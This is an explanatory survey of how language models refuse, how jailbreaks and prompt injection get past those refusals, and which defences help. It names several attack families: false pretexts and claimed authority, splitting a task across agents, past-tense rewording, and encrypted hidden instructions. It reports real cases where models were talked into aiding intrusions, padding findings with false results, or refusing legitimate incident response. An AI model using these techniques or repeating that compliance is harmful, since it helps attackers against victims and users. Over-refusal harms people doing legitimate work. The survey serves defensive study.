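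Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its *d*′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56, and its *c* is 0. After an update, it refuses 97% of harmful requests and 25% of harmless ones. Now *d*′ is 1.88 + 0.67, still about 2.56, while *c* has dropped to −0.60. The model has become stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The company could truthfully announce that the model now misses 3% of harmful requests instead of 10%, but it also refuses 15 more harmless requests in every hundred.

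The same calculation puts the two training studies in a different light.

| Model and training | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues: no safety training | 87.0% | 2.2% | 3.15 | 0.45 |
| Mu and colleagues: human rankings | 99.0% | 15.6% | 3.35 | −0.67 |
| Mu and colleagues: rule-based reward | 94.0% | 5.1% | 3.19 | 0.04 |
| Kim and Kim: Llama, stock sentence and reasons | 98% | 61% | 1.77 | −1.17 |
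| Kim and Kim: Llama, reasons only | 98% | 29% | 2.61 | −0.75 |
| Kim and Kim: Mistral, stock sentence and reasons | 99% | 51% | 2.30 | −1.18 |
| Kim and Kim: Mistral, reasons only | 96% | 25% | 2.43 | −0.54 |

These values are rough. For Mu and colleagues, *H* counts every answer without forbidden content as a refusal. The two studies also used different requests, so only rows from the same study can be compared.

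The rule-based reward balanced the two kinds of error better than human rankings did, but it did not make the model better at telling which requests to refuse. The better balance is still valuable, since a company wants to be able to choose how strict its model is. Mu and colleagues could also shift this balance by changing the proportion of requests to refuse and requests to answer in training. Removing the stock sentence did seem to make Llama better at telling which requests to refuse, but it mostly made Mistral more lenient. Mistral's gain in *d*′ is small, and it probably disappears on MaliciousInstruct, where the model went from refusing everything to refusing 94%.

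### What a system prompt can change

Developers who use someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but they can write a system prompt that tells it to be careful. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth used *d*′ and *c* to measure the effect of such instructions. They tested 13 models on the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, such as instructions to answer directly, to refuse unsafe requests, or to ask when the user's intent was unclear. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with added instructions for cases of doubt.

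The models differed greatly in *d*′, but the prompts changed it little. They had a much larger effect on *c*. Its average was 0.55 when the prompt told the model to answer and 0.30 when it told the model to refuse unsafe requests, and all 13 models moved in that direction. More precise wording had a similar effect:

| System prompt | Average *d*′ | Average *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
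| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

The differences in *d*′ are small enough that they could be due to chance. A model with the values in the first row would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones. A model with the values in the last row would refuse about 80% and 5.8%. So a developer who writes clearer safety instructions gets a model that refuses somewhat more requests, both harmful and harmless.

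The prompts also influenced the models but did not control them. Across all the tests, which included some on conflicting instructions, an instruction to refuse unsafe requests raised the share of refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%. An instruction to ask about unclear requests raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%. A program executing these instructions as rules would respond the same way whenever the condition applied.

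The study provides little evidence about the three leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt, while the ten open models answered 850. A small language model sorted the answers, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105, with most disagreements over whether an answer counted as safe help. The calculation also counts a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, which unfairly penalizes models trained with safe completions.

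### Can a model predict its own refusals?

If training gave a model something like a rule it could consult, the model should be able to predict which requests it will refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, worded in three ways, and then made each request in a new conversation. The requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful.

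| Model | Correct predictions | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

In this table, *d*′ measures how well the predictions separate requests the model went on to refuse from those it answered. It doesn't measure whether the refusals were right. Llama has a higher *d*′ than GPT-5.2 but made more wrong predictions, because it predicted refusal far too often.

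Most of the requests were easy to predict because the models nearly always refused them or nearly always answered them. The models' predictions were much worse where their behaviour varied. GPT-5.2 was right 66% of the time about requests that it usually but not always answered. Sonnet 4 made the most errors on requests that Gondil had classed as "likely harmful", often predicting a refusal and then answering. Accuracy also varied by subject, but differently for each company's models. GPT-5.2 did worst on hate speech, at 82.2%, while both Claude models were right about it at least 98.9% of the time.

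Gondil takes the high scores as a sign that safety training creates representations of harm that the model can use to describe itself. But the scores might have a simpler cause. The question of whether the model would refuse a request contains the request, so the same words that make a refusal likely could also make "yes, I would refuse" likely, even if the model isn't using such representations to describe itself. The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. The main results included partial refusals, in which the model declines one thing and offers another. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

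Predictions like these could still be useful if a company had a person review the uncertain cases. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating for 85% of the requests and was right on 98.3% of those. But Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at that rating, and GPT-5.2 gave full confidence to four-fifths of its mistakes. A reviewer who saw only the uncertain cases would have missed those mistakes.

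## Jailbreaks, or rewording a request so that it is not refused

Someone who rewords a request for a threatening letter until a chatbot writes it has used a jailbreak, because he got what the safeguards were meant to withhold. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define the term more formally in *Jailbroken*. The attacker takes a prompt P that the developer has trained the model to refuse, and submits a changed prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. He can adjust P′ based on the model's replies, but cannot see the model's parameters, change the system prompt or edit earlier messages.

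### Where a jailbreak begins and ends

These limits exclude tampering with the model itself. Arditi and colleagues switched off refusal in open models by altering the numbers inside them, after which a user can ask bluntly for anything. Cisco Talos, a security research group that analysed criminals' AI logs in August 2026, describes an attacker who tried for a long time to persuade one model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. When it kept refusing, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. Only the persuasion was an attempted jailbreak, because the uncensored model had no refusals to get round.

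An ordinary lie about one's purpose is hard to separate from a jailbreak. One test is whether the model's policy would allow the answer if the lie were true. Suppose a man gets a model to write a letter by falsely saying he is a novelist. If a real novelist may have the letter, the model has applied its policy correctly to false facts. But if he says his novel needs working instructions for a nerve agent, a model that provides them has failed to apply its policy, because a real novelist should not get them either. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, both lies count as jailbreaks if the model refuses the plain request but answers it when the lie is added.

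A false claim of permission may or may not be a jailbreak, depending on what the model is meant to allow. Companies hire testers to break into their computers, and the testers do much the same things as criminals. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. If a company's policy lets its model help anyone who claims to own a server, a criminal who makes that claim has lied to a system that is working as designed. Claude Fable 5's filters are supposed to block this kind of work whoever asks, so using the same claim to get the same help from Fable would be a jailbreak. The server's owner is no better off in the first case, but the lie calls for some proof of identity, while the jailbreak calls for better training or a better filter.

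Now suppose the man asks for two harmless paragraphs in separate chats and joins them into a threatening letter. Wei and colleagues' definition, read strictly, does not cover this, because neither answer is on topic for the request he had in mind. The broader definition from the first section does cover it if the safeguards were meant to withhold the finished letter, because the model has given him all of it. Yet every check may have been correct. Glukhov and colleagues have turned this difficulty into a formal argument against filters that judge text by its meaning.

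Sometimes a request needs no jailbreak because the policy doesn't prohibit it. Anthropic, for example, doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, and publishes those prompts itself.

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was partly about this question. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic about the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the White House's report on the incident. According to Moussouris, Fable would not review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but would fix it, and this was just the defensive work the model was built for. Anthropic classed the technique as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that gets only as far as the filters' safety margin. It also found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the filters were set to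 block something that the company did not much mind giving away.

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which runs from 0 to 4, is meant to settle such disputes by measuring the danger. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing rates 0, and the other factors are not scored. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. It would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

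### Two causes in the training

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. The first is that training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. A jailbreak can create such a conflict, so that to refuse, the model would have to disobey an instruction that looks harmless or continue the text in an unlikely way.

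They tested this explanation on 32 harmful prompts, using a jailbreak that dictates how the answer must begin. When it required an eager opening, GPT-4 gave the forbidden help on 7 prompts. That number fell to 2 when the researchers required a plain greeting instead, and was 1 with no jailbreak. A second jailbreak worked on 8 prompts, but on none after the researchers reversed its instructions. The counts are small, but they fit the later finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

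The second cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. Pre-training includes text in many languages, formats and codes, while the examples that teach refusal are much fewer and less varied. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form and follow it, because it has not learned to refuse requests in that form. Wei and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization".

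This cause can make a more capable model easier to attack. When Wei and colleagues put the 32 prompts into a common computer encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode them and gave the forbidden help on one, while GPT-4 could decode them and helped with 11. The researchers conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter will miss a request written in a code it cannot read.

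Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a paper from April 2026, still uses these two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers do not yet understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

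Most publicly known jailbreaks belong to one of five families, though many real ones mix several.

| Family | How it works | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext and role | The user gives an acceptable reason, such as teaching, or assigns the model a character who would comply. | Conflicting aims |
| Claimed authority | The user claims to own the target or to have permission, so that refusing looks like failing a legitimate customer. | Conflicting aims, and no means of checking |
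| Gradual approach | The user starts with harmless requests and moves on in small steps, each of which seems to follow from the last. | Conflicting aims |
| Unusual form or language | The request is in a code, a rare language or an odd format that the model understands but seldom met in safety training. | Narrow safety training |
| Splitting | The user divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless. | Narrow safety training if the parts are in one request, missing information if they are in several |

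*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise classifies claims of an educational or research purpose as a case of conflicting aims. But neither cause explains everything in the last column. A model that receives one harmless part of a plan, or a lie it cannot check, lacks the facts it would need to refuse. Better training helps much less with missing facts than with a request written in an unfamiliar code.

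### Refusals that depend on the tense

The second cause does not require a code. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a question about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if at least one produced an answer that GPT-4 judged harmful. They then repeated the test with questions about the future.

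| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Repetition explains only part of the rise, because the first attempt alone succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The choice of judge matters more. GPT-4o's success rate was 65% instead of 88% when a different model, Llama-3 70B, was the judge, and 73% with a simple rule-based check.

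Changing the tense worked less well on requests for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that those requests contain more conspicuous words, which trigger a refusal in any tense. This resembles Karne's finding that filters react to blunt wording more than to what a person wants.

OpenAI's o1-preview often wrote in its notes that the request might be harmful, but answered anyway because the question was about history. Its answers tended to contain less detail than those of other models, and some of the answers counted as successes would have been of little use to an attacker. The filters in front of OpenAI's o1 models also missed more requests in the past tense, blocking 27% of them on average, compared with 78% of the direct requests.

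A question about the past can be innocent, and a model that refused them all would be useless to historians. But the models seem to have made the mistake of letting the tense decide whether they refused, even where the answer gave the same practical help in either tense.

### Plain requests to break the laws of war

Testing models with undisguised requests shows how reliably they refuse when no one is trying to get past their refusals. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 prompts that openly violate international humanitarian law, which protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war. They based the prompts on the 161 customary rules that the International Committee of the Red Cross has identified, and gave each one to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. Three language models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

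Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 requests. Mistral Large refused the fewest, at 88.8%, and answered 36. The other six models refused between 93% and 99%. Most of these models could therefore recognise a plainly stated war crime, and the high success rates of jailbreaks come from the rewording.

Refusals were weaker when a prompt used technical language or asked for code. When one prompt asked for a program to direct a drone against hospitals, the models objected, but some still wrote part of the program. The purpose was clear from the prompt, so the form of the request was apparently enough to weaken the refusal.

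Claude got a perfect score, but it also answered only 65.5% of the harmless prompts in the study. A system prompt that set out what the law forbids and requires raised this to 94.4%. It also raised, from 24.5% to 98.5%, the share of the 322 harmful prompts that Claude refused with an explanation. This is better than Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts would suggest, perhaps because the instructions covered one narrow field in detail.

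### What attackers do in practice

Researchers choose jailbreaks that illustrate a point or score well, and criminals may prefer others. Talos had unusually direct evidence of this. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos analysts recovered the prompt histories of people who used coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini and had accidentally exposed their files online.

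The attackers usually just said they were allowed to do what they wanted, and the model complied. Some claimed to own the equipment, and others described the work as a hacking contest or a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Splitting a task over several sessions and files also worked. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding.

One operator used an AI model to build a system for mailing tens of millions of addresses in the name of Tubely, a social network from around 2010. The model objected that the people on one of the lists had never joined Tubely and that the messages were close to phishing. The operator replied, without evidence, that Tubely had once had about 50 million users. The model then dropped its objection and added its own innocent explanation for why the lists bore the names of other businesses.

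If the operator's claim had been true, the model could probably have helped, so by the earlier test this was a lie and not a jailbreak. But the names of the lists contradicted the claim, so the model had good reason to doubt it. Training could have improved the model's judgement here, but not if the lie had fitted all the facts.

In another case, the user claimed to be testing a home network's defences against floods of traffic. The model began to object after the user mentioned Android televisions, and the user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. By then the model had written the basic attack tool, and when a user works towards a harmful request gradually, a late refusal withholds only the remaining steps.

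The clearest example of splitting up a task is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins without human involvement, from the first search for targets to lasting access. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and described the tasks in neutral words. No agent was given the overall aim, and Talos found little or no sign that any model refused. The operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia.

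Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published nine months before Talos's analysis, describes a similar operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its members claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive tests. Their software also broke the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work, although it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

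Claude's refusals did not stop the campaign. Anthropic noticed it because the activity went on for so long, then banned accounts and warned the victims over the next ten days. For the organisations already breached, the safeguard that worked therefore came after the harm.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals working alone, now uses the same operating model. Neither company's evidence shows how often the method succeeds, because Talos studied people careless enough to expose their files and Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Anthropic separately counted 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed.

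These cases still suggest that attackers in cybersecurity rely more on the model not knowing certain facts than on the gaps in training that researchers study. This may be peculiar to cybersecurity. Breaking into a computer is legal with the owner's consent, so falsely claiming consent is an obvious tactic. Building a nerve agent is unacceptable no matter who consents, so someone who wants one would need another way past the refusal.

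### Can a model learn to weigh the context?

Developers can reasonably reply that a model can learn to compare a claim with the rest of the conversation, ask for evidence, and limit its help when the evidence is weak. Some of the models in Talos's logs did so. When asked to test a company's systems, one replied that this would be illegal without authorisation and requested the address of a bounty programme or a written agreement. Another would confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system, whether or not there was a bounty.

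Models did not consistently require proof of permission. In the logs of one Portuguese-speaking operator, a model refused to run an attack program against a working website without written permission. In other conversations, a brief claim to own the site was enough to allow attacks on the site's passwords. With another user, repeating that the work was for a bug bounty sometimes got a reluctant model to continue.

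Andriushchenko and Flammarion provide better evidence that models can learn to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They mixed in ordinary conversations, in varying proportions, to keep the model from refusing everything.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Harmful past-tense requests answered at least once in 20 attempts | Harmless but sensitive requests refused |
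|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model applied what it had learned to requests outside the training data, so it did more than memorise examples. The second row also shows a good trade-off, with two-thirds fewer successful attacks and only 3 more wrong refusals in every hundred. Stopping the attacks entirely caused far more wrong refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve this trade-off.

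Learning to resist one family of jailbreak does not necessarily protect a model against the others. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed in Wei and colleagues' tests. It even refused a harmless request in that form, which suggests that it had learned to refuse based on a request's form rather than its content. But for each of the 32 harmful prompts, at least one of the 28 methods they tried got an answer from it. Current models resist such attacks much better, though Anthropic said in June 2026 that every safeguard in the industry was still vulnerable to jailbreaks of limited scope.

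A more suspicious model also refuses people who are telling the truth. According to Cisco Talos, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in in July 2026 when its main cloud-based model refused to analyse the evidence, which delayed the response. The investigators needed help with material that looks just like an attacker's, and any explanation they gave could also have come from an attacker.

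Weighing context therefore works best against stories that conflict with something the model has read. Detecting a consistent lie requires evidence from outside the conversation. Anthropic relies on such evidence for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, by offering it only to organisations it trusts. Its September report found malicious cyber operations that used older or smaller Claude models, but none that used Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable was generally available for only about two of those nine months.

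## Prompt injection, or instructions hidden in what the model reads

A jailbreaker types his own request, while an attacker using prompt injection puts instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email. Suppose a woman who runs a hedge-cutting firm has an AI agent that can read her email, open her files and send messages. When her accountant needs some paperwork, she types "forward the last three invoices", and the agent sends them to him. A week later, a stranger emails her the same words. She has only asked the agent to summarise her inbox, but it sends the stranger three invoices with her customers' names and addresses. A filter that screens for threats or weapons would not flag the stranger's email.

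### Direct and indirect injection

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for a trick that Riley Goodside had demonstrated on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The prompt contained an instruction to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained an instruction to disregard this and write a joke sentence instead. The model wrote the joke sentence, even when a longer prompt included a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A few days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and people soon got it to say that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work.

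These were direct injections, in which the user's own text overrides the developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect injections, in which the attacker puts instructions in something the model will later read for somebody else. They tested these on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on mock applications built on OpenAI's models. Text hidden from visitors to a web page changed how Bing Chat answered questions about the page, and the effect usually lasted for the rest of the conversation. In a mock email program, the model sent the injected message to people in the user's address book. Injection into GitHub Copilot's code suggestions also worked, but much less well inside larger programs.

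| | Attacker | Usual victim | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Whoever the answer helps to harm | The model's safety policy |
| Direct injection | The user | The developer | The developer's instructions |
| Indirect injection | Somebody who writes what the model will read | The user | Outside text has no authority to give orders |

*Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, quotes Willison's test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if an application combines trusted and untrusted text. The man who persuades a model used without an application to write a threatening letter has therefore jailbroken it, but this isn't prompt injection. The translation trick was prompt injection, even though it broke no safety rule.

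An attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, as when text in a web page takes over an agent and also gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. In 2023, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed in a jailbreak prompt, but Greshake and colleagues found that the same sort of text worked when it arrived indirectly. Microsoft's filter evidently checked only what users typed. A developer can fix that by scanning web pages and emails as well, but the scanner then has to distinguish attacks from harmless text.

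### The cure that databases have

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar attack on websites that keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a program builds the query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. Because the command is set before the text goes in, the database can't run the text as a command.

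In 2022 Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with separate inputs for instructions and data. One OpenAI model already had two such inputs, but injection through the data input still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought the separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. Both inputs end up in one sequence of tokens.

A model has to interpret an email to summarise it, whereas a database can store a customer's name without interpreting it. The email must influence what the model writes, or the summary would be useless. The developer wants to allow some kinds of influence and prevent others, but no marker in the text can enforce that distinction.

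David C concluded in December 2025 that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore argues that developers should limit the damage it can do, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protection against them. It took a decade of break-ins for developers to change that practice.

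### One sentence from two senders

The refusals described so far depend on what a text asks for. The request in the stranger's email is harmful because of who wrote it. Forwarding invoices is routine office work, so it isn't something a filter or the model's training is designed to block.

Let *x* be the sentence "forward the last three invoices" and *s* its source. Let *h*(*x*, *s*) be 1 if obeying the sentence would harm the owner and 0 if it would not. Then

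*h*(*x*, owner) = 0 and *h*(*x*, stranger) = 1.

A filter that reads only the text computes some function *f*(*x*), so it gives the same verdict whether the sentence comes from the owner or a stranger, and it is wrong in one of the two cases. Suppose the sentence reaches the agent 50 times in a year, 45 times from the owner and 5 times from strangers. A filter that passes it makes 5 errors, and one that blocks it makes 45. More training examples will not help, because the harmful and harmless cases are the same string. The *d*′ used earlier for refusals is 0 for this sentence, so the developer can only choose how strict to make the filter.

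Real prompt injections seldom look like ordinary requests. Many address the AI directly or tell it to disregard its instructions, which a user has little reason to type. Filters can learn these cues, which is why detectors catch many attacks. But the cues are a matter of style, so an attacker can drop them once they start getting his injections blocked.

A better reply is to give the filter the source of the text, so that it can pass the sentence when it comes from the owner and block it when it comes from a stranger. Anyone who makes this reply concedes that the filter can't rely on the text alone, but the change may still solve her problem.

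The source of an instruction does not always settle whether an agent should follow it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. That instruction is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only text to summarise if she asked for a summary. If the owner of the hedge firm says "do whatever my accountant asks in this morning's email", the accountant's request for invoices carries her authority. But if somebody has broken into his account, the same words from the same address are an attack, and nothing the agent can read would reveal the difference.

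Blocking is also the wrong remedy for much of this text. A filter can block a man's request for a threatening letter without losing anything of value, but the stranger's email should still reach the owner, who would probably like to know that somebody is asking for her invoices. The agent has to read and report the request without obeying it, and a filter that can only pass or block text cannot ensure that.

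### Detectors

Several companies and research groups nevertheless offer classifiers that look for injected instructions. Two studies tested these and other defences, first against fixed attacks written in advance and then against adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reports the results of the first study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the second, *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cheaper test on agents that do banking, travel and office tasks. The figures below are attack success rates. Those from *AutoDojo* are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model.

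| Defence | What it does | *The Attacker Moves Second*: fixed | Adaptive | Ma and colleagues: fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0% | 71% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detects injections | 15% | 90% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26% | 94% | | |
| DataFilter | Removes injected text | | | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 28% | 99% | | |
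| Prompt Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | | |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore orders in data | 62% | 100% | | |
| SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore orders in data | 5% | 96% | | |

The two sets of adaptive figures differ mainly because the attackers had different resources and knowledge. In the first study, they had a great deal of computing power and full knowledge of the defence. In the second, they had six rounds of revision for each target and learned only whether each attempt had worked, which is closer to the position of a stranger sending emails. Without any defence, these attackers succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would have succeeded. That is useful, but the success rate was still far above the 0% that the fixed attacks suggested.

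The risk of injection depends heavily on how the owner words a request. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they left to outside text. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded on 17.3% of requests that specified everything, such as changing an address to one given in full, and on 54.2% of requests that left the action itself open, such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address. An agent given an open request is looking for things to do, so an injection can pass as ordinary data. An owner who says "deal with my email" therefore runs a much larger risk than one who names the invoices and the recipient.

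Detectors also interfere with legitimate tasks. Even when there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. Harmless text can contain instructions too, such as "please send payment to the account below" on an invoice.

Willison objects to detectors because in security "99% is a failing grade", since an attacker can keep trying until he finds the other 1%. If each email had an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who sent 200 different emails would have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure could be lower, but an attacker can send more emails at almost no cost. David C is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, which has the same weakness as any word list.

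A detector can also fail because it cannot read what the model can. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, had shown that a web page could carry encrypted hostile instructions. The safety scan treated the page as fixed text and found nothing wrong. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, had more means of decoding the text. It recovered the instructions while summarising the page and leaked the user's chats and other personal data. Its developer had heard about the flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data when the story came out in August. The same method got past safety rules in Google's Gemini. Townsend (2026), in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, also describes instructions that stay hidden until the system decrypts them.

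A scanner can treat any text it cannot read as suspicious, and Chang and colleagues note that disguising an instruction does not guarantee that it gets through. But this would also flag innocent text, because web pages and files contain plenty that a small classifier cannot read, including text in languages it wasn't trained on. There is also a theorem about the general problem of a filter weaker than the model it protects. Other injections are readable but spread over several pages, each harmless when read separately, so a detector that checks one page at a time misses them too.

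### Labels and ranks

Developers have tried to make the model itself keep track of where text comes from. The simplest method is to mark outside text, for instance by putting it between special tags, and tell the model that nothing in it is an instruction. David C says this makes injection harder, citing work at Microsoft. Spotlighting, the marking method in the table, let through 28% of the fixed attacks and 99% of the adaptive ones.

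Developers can also train models to follow the ranking of instructions from the first section, which gives a tool's results no authority. If this worked perfectly, it would answer the argument from source, because the agent could treat the stranger's sentence only as information. SecAlign, a similar training method, held the success rate of fixed attacks to 5%, but adaptive attacks reached 96%.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that injections work when a model mistakes the role of a piece of text, for example by treating a web page's text as the user's words. A model can resist an injected command either because it identifies the text as web content, not instructions, or because it recognises a kind of attack from its training. Only the first would protect it against new attacks. To find out which was at work, they trained small classifiers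 to detect from a model's internal activations whether it was treating a passage as the user's words, a tool's output or its own notes. They trained the classifiers on identical passages with different role labels, so the classifiers could not rely on style. On realistic text, the classifiers showed that the model treated passages written like a user's as the user's words, even when they were labelled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model confused the roles least to 70% where it confused them most.

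This suggests that current training mostly teaches models to recognise attacks, but it doesn't rule out that a model could learn to follow the labels. Some newer models resist the standard attacks well without added defences. The fixed attack used by Ma and colleagues, for example, succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases. That is progress against attackers who copy old examples, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a new attack. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described the company's training and monitoring against prompt injection but still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", according to Willison.

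### Permissions outside the model

The remaining approach accepts that a stranger may fool the model and limits what the model can then do. David C recommends safeguards built as ordinary software that always applies the same rule. He passes on a simple version of the idea, which is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger cannot forward the owner's invoices, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to either.

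Meta published a similar guideline in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. The hedge firm's agent has all three. Removing its ability to send messages would make it much safer, but the owner would then have to forward invoices herself. Willison thinks the rule is the best practical advice available, but he pointed out that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Meta then relabelled the combinations of two properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

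CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tries to keep all three properties. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. It uses two language models. One sees only what the user typed and writes a short program of steps. The other reads the untrusted text but cannot call any tools. Suppose the owner types "send my accountant the last three invoices; his address is in his latest email". The steps would be roughly these:

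1. Fetch the accountant's latest email.
2. Have the second model find the address in it.
3. Fetch the last three invoices.
4. Send them to that address.

The first model writes this plan before anything opens the email. An instruction in the email to forward the customer list has no effect, because the model that reads it cannot add a step. Willison had proposed such a pair of models in 2023. The DeepMind team found that, in this design, the email could still supply a false address at step 2 and send the invoices to a thief.

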